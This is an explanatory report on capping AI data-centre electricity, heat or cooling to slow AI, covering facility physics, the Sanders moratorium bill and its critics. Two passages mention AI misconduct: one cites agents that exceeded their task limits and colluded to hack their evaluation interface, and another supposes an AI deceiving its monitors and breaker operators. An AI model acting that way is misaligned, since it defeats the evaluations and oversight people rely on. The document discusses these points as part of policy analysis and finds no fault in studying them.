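# Limiting AI through data-centre power and cooling

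## How an AI data centre turns electricity into computation and heat

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of computers that create and run artificial intelligence models, such as those behind chatbots. The computers use electricity to do calculations and give off heat. How much a site can calculate depends on how many chips it can power and keep cool. A government that limited the site's electricity or cooling would therefore limit its computing, and some people who want AI to advance more slowly see this as a practical approach. Governments already restrict data-centre power in several places, but mostly to protect electricity grids, customers' bills or the environment.

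Such a limit could take two forms. A power cap is a binding limit on the electricity that a site, or a group of sites, may draw at any moment. A cooling limit is a binding limit on the heat a site may release, the cooling equipment it may install or the water it may use for cooling. Following one megawatt (MW), or a million watts, through a site shows why either limit would restrict computing.

### From the grid connection to the chip

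Facility power is the total electrical power a data centre draws at a given moment, from the grid and from its own generators. A site that takes 90 MW from the grid and 10 MW from on-site gas turbines has a facility power of 100 MW.

Grid power arrives at high voltage, and transformers step it down, usually to about 400 volts. Backup batteries come next and carry the load if the grid fails. In AI sites, they also smooth out swings in power use. Thousands of chips working on the same model calculate together, pause together to exchange data, and start again, so their consumption rises and falls in step. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes swings of tens of megawatts, around half of a site's rated capacity, in less than a second. Capacitors absorb the fastest part of these swings, and lithium-ion batteries absorb the slower part. Any cap written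 in megawatts would need to state the period over which power is averaged, since peak power can be much higher than the hourly average.

Rectifiers turn the grid's alternating current into the direct current that chips use, and further electronics lower the voltage in steps to around one volt at the chip. Each conversion loses some power as heat, and so does the wiring, where losses grow with the square of the current. Delivering one megawatt of direct current at 400 volts takes 2,500 amperes. At 800 volts the current halves, and the IEA notes that a copper cable a quarter of the size can then carry the same power. Designers of the densest new sites are moving to 800 volts partly for this reason.

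IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment. Suppose it is 0.8 MW of the original megawatt. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power, which here is 1.25. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. The example is fairly ordinary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes a PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators where it has no better evidence (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

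The computing equipment sits in racks, cabinets that each take up less than a square metre of floor. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips holds 72 of them, rated at 1,000 watts each, and draws about 130 kilowatts (kW). So 0.8 MW feeds roughly six racks, or about 430 chips, and those chips account for a little over 40% of the megawatt entering the site. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026), a study of European AI sites, gives similar figures for a large cluster at peak operation: about 40% of facility power goes to the AI chips, and 55–65% to the servers that contain them.

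The chips turn this power into compute. "Compute" can mean either an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the capacity to calculate, measured in FLOP per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about a thousand trillion of them a second in the number format common in training. Analysts often express computing capacity as an equivalent number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that leading sites in mid-2024 had the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

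A data centre can do far less computation than its hardware allows. Nowicka reports that clusters shared by many clients typically use only 30–40% of their hardware's capacity, while cooling, networking and power conversion continue to draw power. A site full of idle chips can still have an excellent PUE, because PUE compares the site's total electricity use with that of its computing equipment and does not measure how much computation the equipment does.

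### From the chip to the outside air

Practically all of the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. A chip's transistors push electric charge back and forth through material that resists the flow, which turns the electrical energy into heat on the spot. The chip does no mechanical work and stores no energy for later. Its results leave the building as pulses of light in optical fibre, which carry a negligible amount of energy. The power used by pumps and fans also becomes heat, through friction and electrical resistance. Batteries can store some energy temporarily, but over a day or a week the heat leaving a site very nearly equals the electricity that entered it.

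Older data centres, with racks of 5–15 kW, remove the heat by blowing chilled air through the room. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20–30 kW a rack, beyond which the airflow becomes impractical. A Blackwell rack draws several times that much power.

Most AI clusters cool their chips with liquid. Metal cold plates sit directly on the processors, and a coolant, typically water, runs through them and along a loop at the back of the rack. That loop transfers heat to a larger one serving the whole facility, which carries it to chillers and then to cooling towers, which release it into the outside air. Some of the densest clusters instead submerge entire servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity, but the heat leaves the site the same way.

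A chiller is a large refrigerating machine that itself uses electricity. Its coefficient of performance, or COP, is the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses. With a COP of 5, a chiller plant would use 160 kW to remove the 800 kW of heat from the computers. In the example, that leaves about 40 kW of the overhead for pumps, fans and conversion losses. The chillers' 160 kW also becomes heat and is released outside with the rest of the heat.

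Data centres often evaporate water in the final stage of cooling, because evaporation absorbs a great deal of heat. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone would use about 1.5 tonnes of water an hour.

Power supply and heat removal therefore have to grow together. Nvidia's 2020 generation of chips drew about 13 kW a rack, the Blackwell generation draws 130 kW, and the announced Rubin generation will reach 600 kW. The IEA points out that cooling equipment must scale with the heat at each step. An operator with spare electricity but no spare cooling has to slow its chips down or leave them off. Cruzes notes that hardware in general is unusable without power or cooling, and adds that this dependence extends to water, so a plan to add computing can fail for lack of a water permit. Limiting either the electricity coming in or the heat going out could thus, in principle, restrict computing.

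### Power, energy and the two kinds of AI work

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over time. A site that draws a steady 100 MW for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 MWh, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site with the same 100 MW connection that runs at half load uses 438 GWh. A power cap would treat the two sites alike. A limit on annual energy would distinguish between them, but it would also let an operator run at very high power for a few months and then stop.

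AI sites use energy for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows the largest training run to date drawing over 100 MW, about twenty times the power needed for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Inference runs the finished model, for users or for research. A single use can take very little energy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would consume less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) a year. That averages under 460 MW, or less than 1% of what data centres use now. However, the same analysis finds that generating video, working through long chains of reasoning or acting as an agent on a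 user's behalf can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

Training and inference also load a site differently. In Cruzes's comparison, the load from training comes in bursts, puts extreme stress on cooling and is hard to move, because the chips must stay tightly synchronised. Inference is steadier and somewhat easier to spread across locations, although it has to stay near its users. But one site can do both at once, and a meter at the gate measures only the total, so a power cap alone would not distinguish a company training a more capable model from one answering customers' questions.

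### The present scale

Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data-centre figures are for capacity, and the sites may draw less. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

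Bigger sites are under construction. The largest on Epoch AI's list is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power and completion projected for 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW in the same year. The IEA puts the planned capacities of 21 large American AI sites at 600 MW to 5,000 MW. The top of that range is more than double Epoch AI's largest figure. Cooling and other overhead cannot explain that gap, so the two organisations presumably differ on how much of the announced building to count. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has since identified 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50,000 MW.

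Data centres of every kind, including the many that do no AI work, used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of about 55,000 MW. Total use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused sites grew by 50%. Earlier in 2026 the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook raised this slightly, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the new figure as roughly 1,000 TWh a year, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. This gives an idea of how much growth a cap would have to hold back, though it is not a forecast of what would happen under one.

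### Why some people see a point of control

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is fixed in place, unlike software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and chips, which can cross a border in a shipping container. It needs land, a building, cooling plant and usually a high-voltage connection, and the developer needs permission for most of these.

A large AI data centre is also hard to hide. Epoch AI, which has no authority to demand information, finds these sites through satellite images, permit documents, company announcements and news reports, and sometimes estimates a site's IT power from its visible cooling equipment. Of the 21 big American sites that the IEA studied, 19 lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Construction also gives some warning, but not much, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's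 *AI data centers*.

All this applies best to the largest sites. Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 MW harder to locate, and together they can add up to a significant amount of power. A 100 MW training run would also need only a small part of New Carlisle's capacity, so a cap on each site might have to be far below the size of today's largest sites to interfere with such a run. A cap that counted only grid power would also miss on-site generation. The IEA expects perhaps 15,000–27,000 MW of on-site gas generation to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

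### Bottlenecks, grid rules and limits on AI

Physical bottlenecks are the most widespread constraint on data centres today. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Nowicka reports that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. Nobody imposed these delays to slow AI, and companies and governments are spending heavily to end them.

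Some rules deliberately restrict data centres to protect the grid rather than to limit AI. According to Nowicka, Ireland has in effect stopped new data centres in Dublin until 2028, and the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively barred new connections until at least 2030. These measures respond to congested networks, so much the same rationale would apply to data centres without AI chips.

A limit meant to slow AI would target computing itself, unlike one meant to protect the grid. If a developer brought its own generators and never connected to the public grid, it would avoid the connection queue and might well satisfy a grid operator, but a limit meant to slow AI would still have to count those megawatts. Similarly, if new chips did twice the calculation for the same electricity, a rule protecting the grid would work as well as before, but a fixed power cap meant to slow AI would allow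 twice the computing.

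## Deciding what the limit is for

A government that wanted to control AI through its electricity could cap power at operating data centres, stop companies from building new ones, or allow new ones under certain conditions. Proposals differ in which of these they would do, and their supporters differ in what they hope to achieve. The best-known American proposal, a bill in Congress, would stop the construction of new data centres but would not restrict those already operating.

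### A halt to construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version (2026), which has the same operative terms. The sponsors want to slow AI itself, and Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill's findings open with ten warnings, most of them about lost jobs. One is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and only one concerns a data centre's size and electricity use.

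The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also cover any site with a capacity or peak load above 20 MW that has either liquid cooling for individual components or racks that can receive at least 20 kW each. Air cooling starts to become impractical at about 20 kW a rack, so these physical criteria describe buildings designed for dense computing. Either test is enough, so the moratorium would cover a 10 MW site that runs AI models at scale, as well as a 30 MW scientific supercomputer that has liquid cooling for individual components but has never run an AI model.

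Companies could not build or upgrade such a site, even if work had already begun. Sites already in operation could keep running with no cap on the power they draw, so an operator using 60% of its capacity could go to 100%. It is less clear whether operators could install new chips in old buildings. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing an old rack with a new one may count as an upgrade. If courts read it that way, the moratorium would come much closer to freezing the country's AI compute. Otherwise, compute would keep growing within existing power capacity as operators replaced their chips.

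The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions and had expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release.
- Government policies would have to prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies.
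- They would also have to create union jobs and win the approval of affected communities.

A Congress that felt it had dealt with the dangers of AI would still have to settle all the rest before building could resume.

The Senate bill would also require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, heat output, cooling chemicals, noise and wages, among other things. The list does not include how many chips a site has or which models it trains, which is an odd gap given the sponsors' aim.

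When the bill was introduced, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Sanders has also proposed restricting AI development directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which he proposed with Casar, would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. This approach directly targets what its sponsors fear, but somebody has to judge what a model can do, or could easily do after modification, which is much harder than counting buildings.

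### Environmental and AI motives

Many people who want fewer data centres have several reasons at once. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), a group that opposes continual economic growth, has proposed a Limits to AI Act. Kirsten Stade's *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) introduces the act, beginning with the danger that AI will escape human control and then turning to electricity, water, air pollution and noise. She presents the act as a way to limit the threats to both humanity and the natural world. Rollo's earlier CASSE essay, *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, also approaches AI through ecology, starting from how human intelligence let one species push so many others to the margins.

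Combining environmental and AI safety concerns may make it easier to build a broad coalition, but the two call for different rules. A data centre with its own solar farm and recycled cooling water could meet most environmental objections and still be used to train a dangerous model. An old, inefficient site that stores bank records may harm the local river but be irrelevant to AI risk. Some people who fear advanced AI oppose a moratorium partly because they expect voters to see it as a left-wing environmental measure, and they worry that a backlash would make later AI safety laws harder to pass.

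### Conditions on the supply of electricity

Some AI safety advocates would use the electricity system for a range of smaller controls. A regulator could attach conditions whenever a data centre sought a grid connection, an upgrade to the local network or room to expand.

The mildest request would be for operators to disclose, before connecting, who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train frontier models or serve users, and what backup generation it has. Auditors could then check the answers. There is some precedent for asking what computers are for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining that starts at 50 kW. The grid company could rely on a certificate from a specialist agency instead of judging for itself whether a model was safe, much as utilities often wait for an electrical inspector's approval before they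 connect a new building.

Conditional access would give operators a reason to cooperate. A regulator could make the size of a site's connection, its place in the queue or its right to uninterrupted supply depend on passing those checks. It could also pace growth by releasing new capacity gradually. For emergencies, the advocates suggest legal powers of curtailment, meaning an ordered or agreed cut in a running facility's power draw. They also want physical shutdown controls, such as breakers that staff can open by hand and software cannot close again. These measures would also have to cover on-site generation.

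Most of these measures attach conditions and would not slow construction much. Advocates want disclosure to be quick and cheap in ordinary times. Pacing is the exception. If a regulator held the releases to a fixed total, pacing would amount to a power cap on the whole group of sites.

The main argument for the approach is that electrical controls would fail in different circumstances from software ones. An AI system that had deceived its human monitors would still depend on power, cooling and maintenance staff, and might have to secure all of them before it could act freely, which could give people time to notice. This works only while dangerous systems need large, identifiable sites, and its advocates accept that it would do little against models that run on scattered or foreign computers. A system that could deceive its monitors might also deceive the people who operate the breakers.

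### Megawatts, calculations and connections

A power cap restricts AI indirectly. A government could instead cap the number of calculations used to train a model, or the speed at which chips can exchange data.

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses 10²⁷ FLOP on a single training run as an example of a calculation cap. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their full speed, would reach that limit in about 290 days. A developer with ten times as many chips could reach it in about a month. A power cap that confined the developer to the smaller site would therefore delay the model by more than eight months but not prevent it. The calculation cap would stop training at 10²⁷ FLOP with either number of chips.

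More efficient chips would let developers do more computation under a power cap, but not under a FLOP cap. Algorithmic progress would weaken both caps, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

A FLOP cap is difficult to enforce because the calculations in a training run are hard to count. Inspectors would need the company's own records or a monitoring device in the chips, and the company might dispute which calculations belonged to the run. For instance, developers often build on an earlier model, so a rule would have to state whether the earlier model's training counted.

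A networking cap would limit the fast links between chips. Large training runs depend on those links, but answering a user's question usually takes only a small group of chips. A rule could permit fast links within small groups and only slow links between them. This would obstruct the largest training runs without affecting most everyday use, so it would be more targeted than a power cap. But inspectors would have to examine equipment inside the data centre, and developers would have a strong incentive to find training methods that need less communication between chips.

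Megawatts are much easier to measure. Utilities already meter them for billing, and one figure can cover a whole site without revealing anything about its models. But that figure doesn't show how much power goes to training and how much to everyday use, so a limit based on megawatts alone would be simple but less well targeted. It may be better to use power to find the sites that deserve attention, and another measure to decide what they may do.

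### The case for capping research compute

Calero objects to data-centre limits for this reason. A moratorium would affect companies that use AI to serve customers as much as those developing more powerful systems. It would slow the spread of less capable AI, even though that spread benefits the economy and gives institutions a chance to adapt. It would also restrict specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little of the risk that worries people.

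Calero would instead cap the compute that AI companies use for research and development. This covers the many experiments that test new methods as well as the final training run, which uses only about 10% of the total. Limiting final runs alone would leave companies free to keep improving their algorithms. The proposal combines a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. A different tax, on the use of the most capable models, would address mass unemployment.

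A power cap lets the company choose which uses to cut. Suppose a company has 1,000 MW, of which 300 MW does research and 700 MW serves customers. A cap that took away 20% would leave it with 800 MW. The company could keep all 300 MW for research and cut its service to customers by 200 MW, or about 29%, which would raise prices for users without reducing frontier research. Or it might protect its paying customers first, especially if it needed the revenue. A 20% cut in research compute, by contrast, would take 60 MW from research and leave service to customers unchanged.

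Research is hard to tell apart from service. Both can run on the same chips in the same hour, and much research now consists of having a finished model generate data, attempt problems or write code, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records, and the company would gain from labelling its experiments as customer work. Calero grants that caps on physical quantities may be easier to monitor and enforce. A power cap is harder to evade by relabelling work, but it restricts research and service alike. That matters less to people whose main worry is unemployment, since widespread use of AI would displace workers.

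The choice between a cap and a tax also applies to megawatts. Calero thinks caps suit harms that appear suddenly past some threshold, such as losing control of a system, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly. A tax would let the most valuable uses continue, but its effect would weaken as companies became willing to pay more.

Governments could also issue a fixed number of tradable allowances, as some do for carbon emissions. Calero doubts that this would work well for compute, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas a calculation in a frontier laboratory carries more risk than one in a start-up. Tradable power allowances would have the same flaw. They might also have a worse one, because they would go to the highest bidders, who could easily be the frontier developers the limit was supposed to slow.

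### Growth, oversight and rivals

Other critics think governments should let the supply of data centres grow. Koopman and Frazier make this case in *The problem with pausing data centers*, written for the Abundance Institute, which Koopman heads. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," they argue, and it would give control over progress to whoever issues the permits. They also think people learn to make AI safe by using it. In 2023 more than 31,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three years passed without a pause, and Koopman and Frazier point out that the predicted catastrophe did not arrive either. Models became more reliable over the same period.

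This is fair evidence against predictions of disaster by 2026, but weaker evidence about systems far more capable than those of the past three years. Stade describes later incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits of their tasks, including a group that colluded to hack the interface used to evaluate them. The argument about learning from use is also stronger against a complete stop than against slower growth, because people could still use AI and learn from it while growth slowed.

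Critics disagree about how much a construction ban would do. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects it to crash the AI market and halt the progress that the market funds. Some people who would like AI to slow down predict that a year-long ban would delay progress by only months, because companies would do more research on the chips they have. Both could be right for a while, since share prices could fall with expected growth while research continued on chips already installed.

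A further objection is that moratoriums distract from regulation. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), written from the political left, argues that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut that will not produce democratic control of AI. Turner Lee and West, in the Brookings Institution article *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, also emphasise holding companies accountable. Supporters of the Sanders bill can reply that it ties the end of the moratorium to new oversight laws, so companies that want to build would have a reason to stop resisting those laws. However, Congress would first have to pass the moratorium over the industry's opposition, and if it had the votes for that, it might well have the votes to pass the oversight laws directly.

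The objection that seems to carry most weight in Washington is about China. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September and warned about Chinese competition. If only the United States stopped building, its companies could lose their lead or move their projects abroad, and somebody else might build equally dangerous AI.

The Senate bill would make it hard for American developers to relocate. It would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws comparable to those required to end the moratorium. But few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would apply to allies as well as rivals, and it would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

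Calero also replies that political opinion may shift enough to allow an international agreement, or that the American lead may grow large enough for the country to slow down alone. The bill's findings lend the first possibility some support, citing the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as open to slowing down if others did the same. Neither condition holds yet, so for now these replies support preparing a limit more than imposing one.

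### Four possible goals

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a limit. A designer has at least four goals to choose from.

**Slower growth.** The permitted power would rise every year, but by less than companies wanted. Electricity use by AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025. At that rate, it doubles in about 1.7 years. Under a cap that rose by 10% a year, doubling would take a little over seven years. Regulators could change the rate as they learned more. Calero prefers a gradual brake to a short pause, partly because a pause can create an overhang, which is unused potential that produces a fast jump when the limit ends.

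The limit can be a **ceiling** that keeps AI below a level of capability people consider unsafe. A fixed power cap does this poorly on its own, because better chips and methods keep increasing what developers can do with the same number of megawatts, and a patient developer can train for longer. The cap would have to fall over time or be combined with a FLOP cap.

A delay meant to give people time to prepare helps only if they do that work, so the rule needs to set out what must be finished and a test for ending the delay. The Sanders bill's test is whether Congress has passed certain laws. Congress could pass them all without scientists having learned anything new about making advanced AI reliable.

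Calero argues that preparation does the most good in a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study its dangers directly but not yet very dangerous. A pause that ended before the window opened might not give researchers any more time inside it. Nobody can be sure in advance when the window will open, and new institutions take years to build, so there is reason to start some of the work early.

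**Emergency interruption.** A government with this goal would want to be able to cut off a particular site quickly, including its batteries and generators, if a system there were attacking computer networks or escaping its operators' control. It might not restrict anyone's electricity in normal times. The bluntness of a power cut is useful here because it stops every calculation, so officials do not have to classify them. They would still have to know which site to cut off, whether copies of the system were running elsewhere, and whether a hospital or bank relied on the same building. A construction moratorium would provide neither this information nor the ability to cut off a site.

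Pursuing one goal can make another harder to reach. Tight limits on grid power would push developers towards on-site generation, which a grid operator cannot switch off. A low cap on each site would encourage companies to spread their chips across many smaller sites, which are harder to find and to shut down together. A government that cared most about being able to shut sites down in an emergency might therefore prefer a few very large sites on the public grid, and be willing to let them grow.

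## Choosing whether to limit power, heat or cooling efficiency

Once a government knows what it wants a limit to achieve, it has to choose what to limit. It could set limits on a site's total electricity use, the heat the site gives off, the water it uses, the heat in each rack or the efficiency of the cooling plant. Simple arithmetic links most of these quantities and shows that some would make poor limits. Requiring more efficient cooling, for example, would let a site do more computing with the same electricity.

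### From cooling efficiency to computing power

In the calculations below, COP is the heat removed per unit of all the electricity used for cooling, including by pumps and fans as well as chillers. The cooling efficiency ratio is an industry-standard measure of this kind. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 30134-7* outlined it in draft, and ISO (2023) published the final version.

The cooling system has to remove the IT power as heat, which takes electricity equal to IT power divided by COP. If there are no other losses:

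facility power = IT power + (IT power ÷ COP)

Dividing both sides by IT power gives the PUE:

PUE = 1 + (1 ÷ COP)

Rearranging gives the power left for the computers:

IT power = facility power × COP ÷ (COP + 1)

For a site with 100 MW of facility power, this works out as follows:

| COP | PUE from cooling alone | IT power, no electrical losses (MW) | IT power, 6% electrical losses (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
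| 3 | 1.33 | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 95.2 | 89.5 |

The last column assumes that 6% of the power is lost before it reaches the computers. This matches the backup power system that a Stanford team, Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), simulated in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*. Lost power turns into heat that the cooling plant must also remove, so a 6% loss lowers every figure by 6%. The best equipment loses less. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) assume total losses of about 2%, which would leave 78 MW for computers at a COP of 4 and 93 MW at a COP of 20.

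Many data centres are far from this standard. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 among the operators surveyed. The average was 2.50 in 2007 but has barely changed since 2018, because old sites stay in use. Large sites tend to be more efficient, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when sites are weighted by capacity. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. At PUEs of 1.52, 1.36 and 1.09, 100 MW of facility power would leave roughly 66, 74 and 92 MW for computers.

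### Why an efficiency standard would not slow AI

If a regulator caps a site at 100 MW and also orders it to raise its COP from 4 to 10, the power available for computers rises from 80 MW to 91 MW. A maximum PUE has the same effect. Without a power cap, neither standard would restrict computing much, because both are ratios and a site of any size can meet them. Some governments set PUE standards to save energy, which is a sensible use for them.

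A regulator could in theory limit computing by forbidding efficient cooling. Forcing a 100 MW site to lower its cooling system's coefficient of performance from 10 to 3 would cut its IT power from 91 MW to 75 MW. Lowering the site's power cap to 82.5 MW instead would cut computing by the same amount and save 17.5 MW of electricity.

Better cooling weakens a power cap, but only by a limited amount. Under a 100 MW cap, a site with a COP of 4 has 80 MW for its computers. Cooling that used no power would give them the full 100 MW, a gain of 25%. A site that starts at a COP of 20 can gain only 5%. These gains happen only once, and at the 2025 growth rate of AI-focused sites, a 25% gain equals less than seven months of growth. More efficient chips are a bigger problem for a cap because chip efficiency can keep improving.

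Air-cooled servers are an exception to the 25% figure because they contain fans, and PUE counts the fans' electricity as IT power even though fans do no calculations. Ko and colleagues simulated a data centre in Tampa, Florida, first with air cooling and then with warm water piped to the chips. The PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, which would suggest a saving of about 13%, but total electricity use fell by 38%. More than half of that saving came from removing the server fans. With the same electricity, the water-cooled version could do about 60% more computing. In this model the fans used more than a quarter of the air-cooled servers' power, so sites where fans use a smaller share would gain less. The largest AI sites mostly use liquid cooling already and have little of this gain left to make, but owners of older air-cooled buildings could still make it under a power cap.

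PUE can also mislead an operator who is trying to save energy. Hot transistors leak more current, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that server power rises by about 0.28% for each degree the coolant warms. Warmer coolant needs less cooling power, so PUE keeps improving, partly because the servers draw more power. In their model of San Francisco, using evaporative cooling, total energy use is lowest with coolant at 21 °C. In Hong Kong it is lowest at 31 °C. An operator under a strict PUE rule might run the coolant warmer than the optimum and waste electricity to comply.

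### A heat cap as a power cap

A cap on a site's total heat would be a power cap measured at a different place, because a site in steady operation gives off as much heat as it draws in electricity. If a 100 MW site has a COP of 4, its computers produce 80 MW of heat and its cooling plant another 20 MW. At a COP of 20, the computers produce about 95 MW and the cooling plant about 5 MW. The total is 100 MW in both cases.

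A heat cap could still have loopholes, depending on its wording. Some sites sell their waste heat to warm nearby buildings. If the rule counted only heat released into the environment, a site that sold 40% of its heat could draw 167 MW under a 100 MW cap. On-site generation, by contrast, adds to a site's heat. A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 150 MW of heat while generating 100 MW, so the rule would have to specify whether that heat counts.

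Electricity is also easier to measure than heat. To measure heat in a liquid loop, an inspector multiplies the flow rate by the liquid's heat capacity and by how much the liquid warms up. In the Tampa simulation, the facility's water warms by only about 5 °C at full load, so an error of 0.1 °C in that difference would change the result by 2%. Many liquid-cooled servers also lose part of their heat to the room, a share Ko and colleagues put at 20%, so an inspector would need to measure the air system as well.

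Heat is more useful as a check on the electricity figures, because a site that draws power from a hidden generator still has to get rid of the heat. Cooling equipment is often visible from above, and Epoch AI uses its type and size to estimate capacity. The true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although the errors Epoch AI has found were smaller. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated an implausible 1,500 MW for a single building.

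The same uncertainty makes installed cooling equipment a poor target for a cap. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, can remove more heat on a cold day than on a hot one, so a site with cooling rated at 100 MW in summer could run well above that in winter. Operators also install spare units in case of breakdowns. A strict cap would discourage them from installing spares, and a looser one would let them use the spares to run more chips.

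### The physical limit on chillers

A minimum COP could also be physically impossible to meet. A chiller takes heat from cool water and releases it somewhere warmer. Heat does not flow that way by itself, so the chiller must do work, and thermodynamics sets the least work required.

Call the heat removed Q, the work W, and the two temperatures T_cold and T_hot, measured in kelvins above absolute zero. The chiller takes in Q at T_cold and releases Q + W at T_hot. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, and the entropy carried by heat is the heat divided by its temperature. So (Q + W) ÷ T_hot must be at least Q ÷ T_cold. Rearranging this gives the Carnot bound:

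maximum COP = T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

A chiller that supplies water at 18 °C (291 K) and releases heat at 45 °C (318 K) can have a COP of at most 291 ÷ 27, or about 10.8, and real machines fall well short of that. No chiller working between those temperatures could meet a required COP of 12.

The bound rises as the two temperatures get closer. Warming the water by one degree raises the maximum COP to 11.2 and cuts the minimum work by 4%. This agrees well with the industry rule of thumb in NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that each degree cuts cooling energy costs by about 4%.

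Warm-water cooling can avoid the Carnot bound because it can work without a chiller to push heat towards a higher temperature. NVIDIA's Rubin servers can take in coolant at 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C, which is hot enough to lose heat to the outside air on a 35 °C day. The site still needs pumps and fans to move the coolant and the air. When Ko and colleagues compared the two approaches over six days in high summer, the chiller and cooling tower drew 260–386 kW, while the fans of the dry cooler that could replace them drew 9–17 kW.

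Zhang and colleagues estimate that good liquid cooling without chillers uses 5–6% as much electricity as the computers, or a COP of about 17–20. Designs now in laboratories could cut this to 1–2%, a COP of 50–100. A 100 MW site could then supply its computers with 96–97 MW, after accounting for electrical losses as well.

Even in hot climates, data centres can avoid chillers for almost all of the year if their coolant is warm enough. The same researchers modelled 57 cities in 19 climate zones. To avoid chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone, evaporative coolers needed coolant at 33 °C and dry coolers needed it at 49 °C. Only Abu Dhabi, taken as a single city, needed one degree more. Coolant at 45 °C, the limit for Rubin servers, would be enough for dry coolers on 77% of the world's land.

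New AI sites are close to delivering nearly all their electricity to the computers, so better cooling could increase the power available for computing by only a few per cent. This makes it easier to allow for cooling when setting a power cap.

### Limiting the heat in each rack

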